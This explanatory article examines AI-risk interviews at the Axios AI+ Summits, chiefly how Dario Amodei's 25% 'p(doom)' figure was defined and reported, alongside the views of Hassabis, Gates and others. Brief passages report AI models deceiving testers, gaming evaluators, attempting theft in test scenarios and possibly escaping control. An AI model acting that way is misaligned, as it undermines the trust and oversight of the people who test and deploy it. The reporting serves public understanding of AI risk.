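# Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen's Axios AI+ Summit interviews on AI risk

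## The Axios AI+ Summits and their hosts

On stage in Washington on 17 September 2025, the journalist Jim VandeHei asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for his "p(doom)", his estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster. Amodei said he hated the term, but put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

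VandeHei is co-founder and chief executive of Axios, an American news company known for newsletters and for short articles built from bullet points, a style it calls Smart Brevity. His co-founder Mike Allen writes the daily newsletters Axios AM and Axios PM. According to his Milken Institute biography, Allen previously worked for Time, the New York Times and the Washington Post, and helped found Politico, where he created the Playbook newsletter. The two also co-write a column, Behind the Curtain, in which they say "we" and mix reporting with argument.

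Axios Live, the events arm of Axios, runs the AI+ Summits, a series of half-day events on artificial intelligence in Washington, New York and San Francisco. Axios journalists interview executives and officials on stage.

### The series since 2023

On 7 September 2023, before the first AI+ Summit, Axios held an evening reception in Washington where two of its policy reporters, Maria Curi and Ashley Gold, led conversations about generative AI. Senator Mark Warner was among the guests. Axios' *Navigating AI’s Power and Possibilities* (2023) also mentioned a "sponsored segment" with executives from IBM and NASA, so Axios was already combining journalism with paid stage time before the summits began.

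The first AI+ Summit took place in San Francisco on 8 November 2023. The interviewers Axios (2023) named were staff reporters. Ina Fried, Axios's chief technology correspondent, interviewed the actor Justine Bateman and Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, while Ryan Heath interviewed Tom Siebel, who runs the software company C3.ai. Gold and Curi led a separate policy discussion, which Axios (2023) wrote up for its policy subscribers. Most of the day's coverage was about competition, copyright, government purchasing and the future of actors.

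At the Washington summit on 28 November, Allen brought up the larger danger. Axios (2023) scheduled him to open the day with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and later to interview Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. Fried was to interview Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary. Gold was to interview Senator Amy Klobuchar and Rohit Chopra, the head of the federal consumer finance regulator, and Curi was to interview Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology.

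Schmidt told Allen that the guardrails companies put on their products "aren't enough". According to the summary by Axios (2023), the capabilities those guardrails would have to control could endanger humanity within five to ten years. Schmidt said the danger would come when a computer "can start to make its own decisions to do things". It might, for instance, discover that it had access to weapons, and nobody could be sure it would tell the truth. He said that two years earlier people had expected that moment to be 20 years away, but some experts now thought it was two to four years away. He compared the situation with the 18 years it took to get a test-ban treaty after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In the same interview, he said he was optimistic about AI doctors and tutors. His interview was part of the series nearly two years before Amodei's 25% estimate.

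In 2024 Axios held summits in New York and again in San Francisco. Axios (2024) advertised a livestream from New York for 5 June. According to the Axios agenda, Fried closed that programme with Jake Loosararian of Gecko Robotics. The San Francisco date, 17 December, comes from old text on an event page that Axios (2025) reused for a later summit. The page also has a stray line, with a Pacific time, that pairs the business editor Dan Primack with OpenAI's Jason Kwon. That line probably belongs to the December programme, though the page doesn't give a date for it.

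Axios held three summits the following year. The first was in New York on 4 June 2025, and Axios (2025) described its theme as AI advancing faster than oversight. The Amodei interview opened the Washington summit on 17 September. The speakers Axios (2025) listed for the San Francisco summit on 4 December included Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the California state senator Scott Wiener. Fried interviewed Sarah Bird, Microsoft's product chief for responsible AI, at the same event.

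In March 2026 Axios expanded the Washington summit into a three-day "Takeover Week", with a defence event on Monday, a reception on Tuesday and the summit on Wednesday the 25th. Axios (2026) announced speakers including Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, and Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner. Allen interviewed Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president. The summit appears to be the third in Washington, after those in November 2023 and September 2025, though Axios called it the fourth annual one. Axios may have been counting calendar years or including the 2023 reception.

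The New York summit followed on 3 June 2026 and the San Francisco summit on 3 December. For San Francisco, Axios (2026) announced Bill Gates, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, and Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The advance list of moderators included Fried and Curi but not VandeHei or Allen, although Axios had more names to add.

The founders do only some of the interviewing, but they have had prominent slots. Allen's conversation with Schmidt opened the first Washington summit, and VandeHei's with Amodei and his Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opened the 2025 summit. Gold, Curi and Fried have done many of the interviews with legislators and regulators.

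### Half a day, by invitation

The September 2025 summit ran from 1 pm to 7 pm at the Mellon Auditorium in Washington. Attendance was by non-transferable invitation, but anyone could watch the livestream. The stage programme takes up only part of a summit. For the June 2026 summit in New York, Axios scheduled three hours on stage, from 2 pm to 5 pm, followed by a two-hour reception.

The interviews are short. Most of the journalists' guests at the New York summit in June 2025, including Governor Kathy Hochul, were scheduled for 15 to 20 minutes. That leaves speakers little time to define terms or lay out an argument, so a single number given in an interview may come without much explanation.

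Axios tells prospective sponsors on its page for the series that 66% of audience members are at director level or above and that 15% hold top executive posts. A lab leader who speaks there is addressing people who buy AI products, people who write rules for those products, and the wider public that sees the articles afterwards.

Companies pay to sponsor the summits, and sponsors' executives speak in segments called View From the Top. These are separate from the journalists' interviews and shorter, at about ten minutes each in the running order for the 2025 New York summit. Axios' publisher, Nicholas Johnston, was scheduled to interview executives from two sponsors at that summit, the consultancy BCG and the software firm Workato.

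Axios (2025) disclosed three sponsors for the September 2025 summit in Washington: the Center for Audit Quality, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Intuit. Anthropic was not a sponsor then, but Axios (2026) listed it as one for the March 2026 summit, along with Accenture Federal Services, Adobe, Allison, Build American AI, Skydio and UnitedHealth Group. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, spoke in a View From the Top segment, where she said that over 70% of Americans want the government to play a role in the future of AI and called this "a call to action for all of us". Anthropic also sponsored a separate Axios event in Washington on 9 June 2026 about how public institutions should adapt (Axios, 2026).

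By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was a paying sponsor of Axios, whose chief executive had interviewed Anthropic's chief executive the previous September. This commercial interest bears on how one reads Axios' later coverage of Anthropic. But the sponsorship came after the interview, so it is not evidence that Anthropic bought the interview, and it does not show that money shaped any question or headline. Axios (2025) also listed Meta as a sponsor of the San Francisco summit in December 2025, and Allen interviewed Meta's president less than four months later, at a summit Meta did not sponsor.

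On its page for prospective sponsors, Axios promises events that bring its "journalism to life" but gives no policy on whether sponsors have any say over guests, questions or coverage. A published policy would help. Both Washington round-ups name the sponsors near the top and put their executives' remarks at the end, under a separate heading. Heck's words therefore appear as sponsor content and Amodei's as news. These labels show readers where the words came from, but not who influenced the events or the coverage.

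### From the stage to the page

Axios can get several articles from a session that lasts minutes. For example, it produced at least four written items from the Amodei and Clark interview within two days, and they differ in which parts they include.

One was the article about the 25%. Another was the lead item in that afternoon's Axios PM newsletter (Axios, 2025), which was headlined "AI's growing threat to human workers" but opened with a sentence about computer chips and China. It ended with links to three more stories, labelled "Chips", "Jobs" and "Claude" (Anthropic's AI model). The round-up of the whole summit had one sentence on Amodei, about chips and jobs. Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025), published on 18 September, presented the jobs part of the interview as one side of what Axios called a "stark divide" at the summit over displaced workers.

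The first article reported Amodei's 25% odds of catastrophe, but the newsletter item and the round-up left them out. Someone who read only those two would have thought he had gone to Washington to talk about export policy and unemployment. Both versions are accurate as far as they go, but Axios chose what to include and wrote much of the wording. The newsletter's opening line, that chips may be America's only remaining advantage over China, is a paraphrase, and Amodei's own words appear only in the quotations below it.

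The interview recording, which went up on YouTube, is the best check on all this. Other outlets could work from it directly, as Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* did.

Axios also labels some of these items "exclusive", including Allen's interview of Powell McCormick, published as *Meta president says AI is "the transformation of humanity"* (2026). Axios had advertised her in advance as a speaker on a public livestream, so the label can only mean that the interview was Axios' own.

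### "Doom", and two columns from 2025

The notation p(doom) comes from probability theory, where p(X) is the probability of an event X. The number people give for p(doom) is a personal judgement rather than a calculation. "Doom" has no agreed definition and usually no deadline, so two people who both say 20% may have different disasters in mind, over different periods.

Axios has used "doom" in more than one way. Its article on Amodei's answer defined p(doom) as the chance that things "go south" with AI, and "specifically that it destroys humanity". A year later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described doom as "a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe", from people turning powerful AI into a weapon to advanced systems escaping human control. This later definition covers routes rather than a single outcome, and some of them could stop well short of extinction.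 The same article set Amodei's 25% beside an estimate of 10% to 20% by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer. Hinton's figure was explicitly for human extinction, while Amodei's words on stage were the vaguer "really, really badly".

The narrow definition came from VandeHei and Allen, who had been writing about Amodei's warnings for months before the September interview. Their first column on the subject, "A white-collar bloodbath", appeared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025 and was based on an interview at Amodei's office in San Francisco. He told them that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, and that companies and government should stop "sugar-coating" it. He also suggested a "token tax", which would give the government perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model to redistribute.

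VandeHei and Allen acknowledged that it was odd for Amodei to warn about products he had spent that same day promoting on stage. Amodei raised the matter himself. He said that when AI companies tell people to worry, critics answer that they are "just hyping it up", and that these sceptics should then ask, "Well, what if they're right?" VandeHei and Allen also disclosed that Axios, their own company, requires managers to explain why AI won't be doing a job before they get approval to fill it.

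Much of the column is in the authors' own words, so only the lines attributed to Amodei can be taken as his forecast. They say that lawmakers "don't get it or don't believe it" and that chief executives are afraid to talk. Most of the account of companies suddenly replacing staff en masse is also in their words, though they introduced it as what "Amodei and others fear".

On 16 June VandeHei and Allen used his question, "What if they're right?", as the title of a second column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. They acknowledged that they were applying it to a different claim, which they called the "most outlandish" in AI, that models could exceed human intelligence, slip out of control and threaten human existence. By Axios' count, at least ten people had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology's power. The companies cannot fully explain why their models respond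 as they do, and engineers running tests had repeatedly caught models trying to deceive people about their aims. Given these problems, commercial pressure to build systems that work with little supervision, and rivalry with China, they saw little that would stop a model from going rogue.

Resignations and opaque models are reasons to take the danger seriously, but they do not establish its probability. For that, the column relied on what prominent people had said. Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%, and the podcaster and AI researcher Lex Fridman had said about 10%. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but expected humanity to rally against it as it grew. VandeHei and Allen gave Amodei's p(doom) as 10–25%, defining the term as the probability that superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond human ability, destroys humanity. They then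 restated the makers' odds as "1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5", although 25% is one in four, and asked whether readers would board a plane at such odds.

When VandeHei asked Amodei in September for his estimate of the risk from AI, VandeHei had already published a figure attributed to Amodei and told readers that it referred to human extinction.

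## Dario Amodei's 25 percent estimate and how it was reported

Axios described VandeHei's question in two ways on the day he asked it. In its article, Axios wrote that he had asked for Amodei's "(p)doom number", which it explained as the chance that AI destroys humanity. In a post on X, it wrote that he had asked how likely it was that AI "ends in disaster". Most of humanity could survive a disaster, so Amodei's answer means something different under each description.

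Amodei first objected to the wording, saying "I really hate that term." He then gave his odds in his own words, 25% for "really, really badly" and 75% for "really, really well". None of the remarks Axios quoted from him mention extinction.

The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a middling future in which AI is useful but disappointing. Amodei accounts for this in a longer version of the answer, published by the aggregator OfficeChai, by saying there is little room between the two outcomes. He also names three routes to the bad one: autonomous danger from the model itself, national security, and jobs. Axios, Windows Central and TechRadar did not quote this passage, so its wording relies on OfficeChai's version.

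VandeHei also asked whether Anthropic feared creating a monster. "We worry a lot about that," Clark answered, according to Windows Central. He said this was why the company had invested so much in mechanistic interpretability, the study of an AI model's internal workings to find out how it reaches its outputs. He compared it to an MRI scan. Researchers would use it to work out a model's motivations, and could retrain or adjust the model if they found something dangerous.

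The case for this research is that a model's behaviour can mislead the people testing it. Windows Central reported that newer models had learned to cheat by writing programs that trick evaluators into giving them higher marks. Axios's article on the 25% estimate cited a June 2025 Anthropic study in which chatbots used deception and tried to steal corporate secrets in fictional scenarios. A model that can fool a coding test might also pass a safety test without being safe, and examining its inner workings would give engineers a second source of evidence.

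But Clark was describing something Anthropic was "aiming to do", and a scan helps only if engineers can fix what they find. A year later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to make AI far more capable than humans reliably do what people intend. VandeHei and Allen quoted him in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

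### Three routes and one number

If OfficeChai's version is right, Amodei's 25% is the chance of things going very badly, not the chance of extinction. Mass unemployment could count as going very badly even if nobody died of it.

Suppose the three routes are independent and equally likely to lead to disaster, and there is a 25% chance that at least one of them does. If each has probability *p*, the chance of avoiding all three is (1 − *p*)³ = 0.75, which makes *p* about 9%. The chance of disaster from the model itself would then be about 9%, and the chance of extinction by that route would be lower still, because people could lose control of an AI and survive.

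This is an illustration, not Amodei's own breakdown, and its assumptions are doubtful. The three routes are probably not independent, for example, because a government racing a rival might take more risks with its models. If all three always went wrong together, each could have a probability as high as 25%. Under any assumptions, Amodei's probability of extinction can't be higher than 25%, because that figure covers every way things could go really, really badly, including extinction.

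In TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, Eric Hal Schwartz called the bad outcome a "society-ending disaster" and said that Amodei had given the figure "blithely". He wrote that by "badly" Amodei meant threats to societal systems, existential risks, badly misused AI and runaway outcomes, but he offered no quotation to support this. His list is broader than extinction and in that respect closer to OfficeChai's version.

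Schwartz compared the odds to a one-in-four chance of your car exploding "every time you turned the key". The comparison makes the risk sound much worse than Amodei's figure does, because he was giving a single probability for how AI turns out overall. A car with those odds would have about a 94% chance of exploding within ten starts.

Windows Central described the 25% chance in three ways in one article. The headline says AI "could threaten job losses and security risks", the line below it says "disaster", and the closing paragraphs refer to AI "dooming us all". The headline is garbled, but it includes two of the three routes in OfficeChai's version. The writer may have had the longer answer in mind, or may just have combined the interview's main topics in one line.

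### 10% to 25% since 2023

Axios also wrote that Amodei had been "on the record" with 25% before. He had, but as the top of a range.

The earliest of Amodei's estimates discussed here dates from July 2023, when the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn asked him at a conference in Utah whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist. Amodei guessed that things would "go really well" but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong", according to Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*. He was already contrasting "really well" with "wrong", and he defined "wrong" no more precisely than he would define "really, really badly" two years later.

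At the same event, Amodei sorted the dangers by when he expected them. He said bias and misinformation were already here. He thought that within a couple of years people would be able to do "very bad things" with models that had become better at science, engineering and biology. Later, models that can act in the world might become too autonomous to stop or control. He placed existential risk at "the extreme end" of that last danger and said people shouldn't "freak out about" it yet. He did not say which of these dangers his 10% or 20% included.

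He was more specific that October on the Logan Bartlett Show, a technology podcast, where he put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. IBTimes UK reported that he was considering the risk of the model itself going wrong, as well as the risk of people, organisations or states misusing it, or of AI causing conflict among them. He was already combining several routes to catastrophe by 2023, which makes OfficeChai's version of the 2025 answer more believable. However, the routes IBTimes UK quoted did not include unemployment.

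The 2023 coverage changed the meaning in the same way Axios later did. TheBlaze's *Google invests $2 billion in AI company* quoted the full range in its text, but its headline gave a "one in four chance of destroying humanity". NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) reported that Amodei had warned of a one-in-four chance of "wiping out humanity". Both led with the top of his range, and both turned a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation into extinction, even though a great many people could survive the collapse of a civilisation.

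In June 2026, after the Axios summit, Amodei spoke to Emily Chang of Bloomberg. According to the summary published with the transcript of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he reaffirmed a 10–25% chance of "civilizational collapse". He also argued that Anthropic's actions lower that probability more than they raise it.

The simplest explanation of Amodei's 25% figure at the Axios summit in September 2025 is that he gave the top of his usual range and left out the bottom. His range went from 10–20% to 10–25% within a few months in 2023, and it was also 10–25% in June 2026. The full series gives little support for the idea that he had become more pessimistic, though the July 2023 and September 2025 figures alone might suggest it.

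### What Musk, Hinton and Christiano were estimating

In the same article, Axios set Amodei's answer beside Elon Musk's p(doom) of "as high as 20%". Musk was answering a narrower question. ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders*, a campaign group's collection of dated quotations, includes his exchange with Senator Ted Cruz in March 2025. Cruz asked how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". Musk said "20% likely, maybe 10%", and gave a timeframe of five to ten years when Cruz asked for one. Amodei's answer on stage had no defined outcome or deadline, so his higher number doesn't show that he thinks extinction is more likely than Musk does.

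Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% estimate is also for extinction, but it seems to allow for the opinions of people who disagree with him. According to ControlAI's collection, he said in June 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%, but that he did not use that figure because other people think the risk is lower. Amodei has not said whether his own range makes a similar allowance.

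Paul Christiano, who once led language model alignment at OpenAI, gave two very different estimates of AI risk in a 2023 interview on the Bankless podcast. He said there might be "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level, according to Fortune (2023), and put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10–20%. His view of the future was the same in both cases, but the estimates were for different outcomes, and a headline writer could have used either as his p(doom).

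These estimates are also too rough for small differences between them to mean much. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quoted him and added that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The speakers who gave 20% and 25% probably differ more in what they mean by disaster than in how worried they are.

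### The number after Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned on X that AI developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity this decade. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and estimated the chance at above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said developers believed AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios.

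Hubinger's estimate was clearly about extinction. In its article on the reaction, Axios wrote that AI's most influential figures had echoed his position for years, citing Hinton's 10–20%, Musk's 20% and Amodei's 25%.

This time Axios quoted Amodei's words and left out the "destroys humanity" gloss. But a reader who sees his 25% third in that list will naturally take it for an extinction estimate, and the highest of the three. The comparison would have been fairer if Axios had said that his figure covered more than extinction. Amodei still belongs in the debate, since he has never treated extinction as impossible. In 2017, three years before he left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, he said he could see no reason in principle why an artificial general intelligence couldn't destroy humanity, according to ControlAI.

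Axios reported the figure better in an explainer the same week. The explainer gave his estimate as a 10–25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome" and noted that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or humanity losing control of society. Axios also published his single figure of 25% within days of the explainer, but without explaining how much the definition varies.

### Marketing, panic and Amodei's reply

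Critics have long suspected that AI executives benefit from such warnings. Victor Tangermann's Futurism article *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human Civilization* argues that companies appeal to investors by making AI look powerful enough to devastate humanity and then presenting themselves as the remedy. David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fearmongering to influence regulators. The Decoder reported that Amodei rejected the accusation.

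The evidence on investors is mixed. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public when Coxon resigned, and Axios noted that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications disaster or deliberate "fear marketing". Two days after the resignation, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) called the potential for an AI apocalypse "surprisingly bullish", as one would expect if Tangermann's argument is right. But The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the warning could complicate the share sale, so if the post was marketing, it was risky.

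Coxon denied that the fear was "a marketing stunt". He wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down what they say to the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. If he is right, commercial pressure makes public estimates too low, the opposite of what the critics claim. Consistent with this, Ma (2026) observed in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei had softened his warning about jobs as Anthropic and OpenAI moved toward stock market listings.

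Amodei's 2017 remark also counts against the idea that he took up the subject to sell Anthropic. So does Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from public release, if one accepts his account of it. He told Chang that the reason was the risk of cyberattacks, and that the decision had hurt the company commercially.

VandeHei and Allen answered the charge of hype by citing their own reporting. They wrote that they had talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months, and that those people sounded increasingly "spooked". The two thought it "reckless" to dismiss these insiders, because they see models that the public does not. The interviews are decent evidence that the fear is sincere, but they do little to support any particular percentage, and VandeHei and Allen conceded that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise".

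Sincere warnings can still cause needless panic, a concern Amodei partly accepts. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. He complained that some of the "least sensible voices" had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and that a backlash was bound to follow. He wanted people to discuss the risks carefully. He fell some way short of that when he gave a bare percentage on a conference stage for a term he says he hates.

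Amodei argues for speaking up anyway because people can prepare only for what they have heard about. He made this argument about unemployment at the Axios summit. He said he couldn't be sure it would happen, but that it was likely enough that Anthropic felt a need "to warn the world about it and to speak honestly", Axios reported. He told Chang much the same in June 2026, and complained that people cut his remarks down to "the three seconds of 'doom is coming'" and drop the solutions he proposes.

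Amodei gave his fullest reply in a long post on X on 15 August 2026, about three weeks before Coxon resigned. According to Ma, he denied that he had been too negative and pointed to essays in which he had given the benefits as much space as the risks. He blamed social media clips for making him sound gloomier than he is. He agreed that the public has a negative view of AI, but called this "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies and governments that goes back decades. He argued that an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer would only look deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. Until they do, he argued, being honest about the risks is right in itself and loses no more public trust than avoiding the subject.

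The complaint about clips applies to Axios' post on X, which quoted the 25% and left out the 75%. It applies less to the article, which gave both numbers but put only the 25% in the headline. Amodei had also left out the lower end of his range.

The argument about trust is harder to assess because nobody can observe how the public would have reacted if executives had said less about the risks. Amodei has continued to speak out. Five days after Coxon's resignation, he told CBS News that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI and that "we need to slow down".

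## Catastrophe warnings from Demis Hassabis and Bill Gates

Mike Allen interviewed Demis Hassabis at the San Francisco summit on 4 December 2025, eleven weeks after Amodei gave VandeHei his 25% estimate. Hassabis runs Google's AI lab, DeepMind, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He would not put a percentage on the chance of catastrophe, but he did forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or outdoes humans across the full range of cognitive tasks, would arrive.

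Hassabis told Allen "we're definitely not there now" on AGI and guessed that it was "like 5 to 10 years away", according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks*. TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, an unsigned summary of the recording, reports that he would require AGI to have "all the cognitive capabilities we have", including invention. He called current models "jagged intelligences", as good as someone with a PhD in some areas and flawed in others, and said they could not yet keep learning or plan far ahead.

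Hassabis thought that scaling, which means training bigger models with more computing power and data, was necessary but might not be enough. He guessed that AGI would also take "one or two more big breakthroughs" as large as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, or AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Axios ended its article by stating that "AGI is coming", without mentioning there that Hassabis thought it depended on further breakthroughs.

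Hassabis was vaguer about present dangers. Asked about catastrophic outcomes such as cyberattacks on energy and water systems, he said "that's probably almost already happening now", though "maybe not with very sophisticated AI yet". Axios called such attacks "a clear and present danger", but his wording was less firm and left open whether anyone had yet carried out a serious attack of this kind with AI. He called infrastructure "the most obvious vulnerable vector" and gave the threat as one reason Google works so hard on cybersecurity.

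Besides those attacks, which need a human attacker, Hassabis was concerned about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. He expected them to be close to handling whole tasks within a year. According to a secondhand account of the interview, he warned that such systems could "deviate" from their intended goals and "jump the guardrail". Keeping criminals away from a powerful model doesn't prevent it from misbehaving while working for a legitimate customer, but better security at a water plant helps against both criminals and misbehaving models.

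Hassabis expected the market to help make AI agents safer. He argued that business customers want guarantees, so a company whose model misbehaves will lose sales to more responsible ones. This is plausible for failures that customers notice and that harm them directly. The argument is weaker for harm to third parties, and weaker still for a disaster so large that losing customers afterwards hardly matters.

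### "Non-zero" and the case for a number

According to TeamDay, Hassabis said that p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, was "non-zero" and that precise percentages were "nonsense because no one knows". He added that if the risk is non-zero, "you must put significant resources and attention on that". Axios had put Amodei's estimate in a headline in September, but its article on Hassabis left out his refusal to give one.

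It isn't entirely clear what he called non-zero. In the other account, the word refers to the chance that an advanced system jumps the guardrail, which could happen without causing a disaster.

Taken literally, a "non-zero" chance could be one in a billion or nine in ten, so the term commits a speaker to almost nothing. In September 2026, Axios wrote that Anthropic researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had put the chance above 10%. A policymaker who heard only "non-zero" could not tell whether Hassabis agreed with Hubinger or thought him wildly alarmist.

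The second half of Hassabis's answer commits him to more than a non-zero probability of catastrophe. Many absurd disasters have a non-zero probability, and nobody spends significant resources on them. So he must think this one is likely enough, given how bad it would be, to justify significant resources to prevent it.

A safety measure pays for itself if the probability of the disaster is above *C* / (*rL*), where *C* is the cost of the measure, *r* is the fraction of the risk it removes, and *L* is the damage the disaster would do. Suppose the disaster would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, and the measure removes a tenth of the risk. If the measure costs $10 billion, the probability has to be above 0.1%. If it costs $1 trillion, the probability has to be above 10%.

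These invented figures show when the size of the risk estimate matters. People who put the risk at 1% and at 25% can agree on the cheap measure but not on the expensive one, and calling the risk "non-zero" doesn't help resolve that disagreement.

The best reason for refusing to give a probability is that there is no agreed method for calculating one. A weather forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about seventy of them, but nobody has a comparable record of encounters with superhuman AI. Two experts can look at the same evidence, estimate 2% and 40%, and have no way to find out who is closer. A percentage then makes a hunch look like a measurement, and a headline can easily leave out its definition, as happened with Amodei's.

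But this argument counts more against precise numbers than against numbers in general. A range such as Amodei's usual 10–25% leaves room for a good deal of ignorance but still excludes one in a million. Hassabis also gave Allen a range for when AGI will arrive, and there is no agreed method for estimating that either. He could reply that he watches AI progress from inside a leading lab, and that anyone will be able to check his forecast within a decade. The probability of catastrophe depends on much that he can't see from there, including what governments and criminals will do. The two forecasts do differ in this way, but only by degree, and his AGI forecast also turned out to be unstable.

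### Hassabis's shrinking timeline

By May 2026 Hassabis still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as a possibility, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that he expected it within two to three years.

Part of any such change comes from the passage of time, because a fixed date gets closer every month. Converting the forecasts into dates removes that effect. Hassabis's "5 to 10 years" in December 2025 meant the end of 2030 to the end of 2035. His "two to three years" in October 2026 meant late 2028 to late 2029, which doesn't overlap with the first range. In ten months the early end moved about two years earlier and the late end about six, so Hassabis mostly dropped the later dates from his forecast.

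The change shows that the first range deserved little confidence. It is also a good argument for giving numbers, because anyone can see that Hassabis changed his mind and by how much. His description of the risk of catastrophe as "non-zero" would have remained accurate even if his private estimate had risen from 1% to 30% over the same months.

In May he attributed the shorter forecast to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. He pointed to agents: "We can see agents really happening now". He also described "soft self-improvement", in which AI coding agents make the engineers who build AI more productive. He said that models were not yet improving on their own but that all the leading labs were focused on getting there. He acknowledged that such systems carried risks as well as speeding up research.

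At Google's developer conference that month, Hassabis had said that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", referring to a point beyond which AI changes the world too fast for anyone to predict. He told Axios that he had chosen some of his terms to be "a little bit provocative" because governments, economists and the public were not preparing. He said this only about his language, but the same motive may have partly influenced the dates he predicted. He also called Anthropic's Mythos model "a good warning shot across the bow".

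Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in July Hassabis went further and called for a US watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown "if dangers mount". A slowdown would be expensive, so someone would have to decide when the dangers were great enough to justify it. Officials could test whether models had gained particular dangerous abilities, without having to agree on p(doom). Gaining such abilities seems a more workable trigger than a percentage, and Bill Gates soon claimed that models had already reached that point.

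### Gates on stage in December 2026

Ina Fried, rather than VandeHei or Allen, interviewed Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates at the San Francisco summit on 3 December 2026. *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality* (Bragg, 2026) quotes him as telling her that he "would be stunned if there's any week in the next several years" without a significant cyber event in the news.

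The headline is stronger than the quotation. A "significant cyber event that makes the news" need not be a major attack, and Gates does not say in the quotation that AI has to cause it. The forecast is easy to check, but so broad that it could come true without providing much evidence about AI.

Gates said the world was heading toward relying on AI to watch for cyber threats and protect financial systems and power grids. He thought it a misconception that people could then simply turn these systems off, because doing so might cut power to hospitals or disable the country's cyber defences. This differs from the familiar worry that an AI will resist being shut down, because the "off switch" Gates described may work but people would be afraid to use it.

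Bragg also reported that Gates hoped a string of AI-related incidents would get the United States to "wake up", and that he praised everyday uses of the technology, such as help with paperwork and government benefits.

Gates had made a blunter claim in a September interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. According to *The most dangerous thing* (Constantin, 2026), he said that AI had crossed danger thresholds in both biology and cyber early in 2026, and that leaving the industry to regulate itself was "insane". Bragg's report of the summit does not include the claim about thresholds. If Gates specified the thresholds, that claim would be more useful than "non-zero", because researchers can test what a model enables people to do. Helping a novice with a known pathogen, for example, is a much lower threshold than helping an expert design a new one.

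The same month, Gates warned that AI was powerful enough to trigger events causing a "billion deaths". That would be about one in eight people alive, a catastrophe but not extinction. Gates did not say how likely this was, and Amodei, who had given a probability, had not said how bad the outcome would be.

### The letter to Congress

The day after the summit, Gates published an open letter urging the new Congress to act on AI in its first 100 days. Fried (2026) covered the letter for Axios in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*. Gates wrote that he had until now favoured the fastest possible technological progress but felt differently about AI, according to *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026).

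Gates had also changed his mind about the nature of AI. Three years earlier, he had called its risks "real but manageable" and compared the disruption to the arrival of the personal computer or the internet. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, he called that comparison "totally misleading" and argued that AI is the first technology that can think like a human, and that it will soon be substantially better than people at most tasks.

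Two of the seven steps in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) bear directly on catastrophe. One is to require safety testing, government oversight and reporting of serious incidents for powerful models. The other is to invest in AI-powered defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. The remaining steps include a central federal body for AI policy, protections for children and preparation for job losses.

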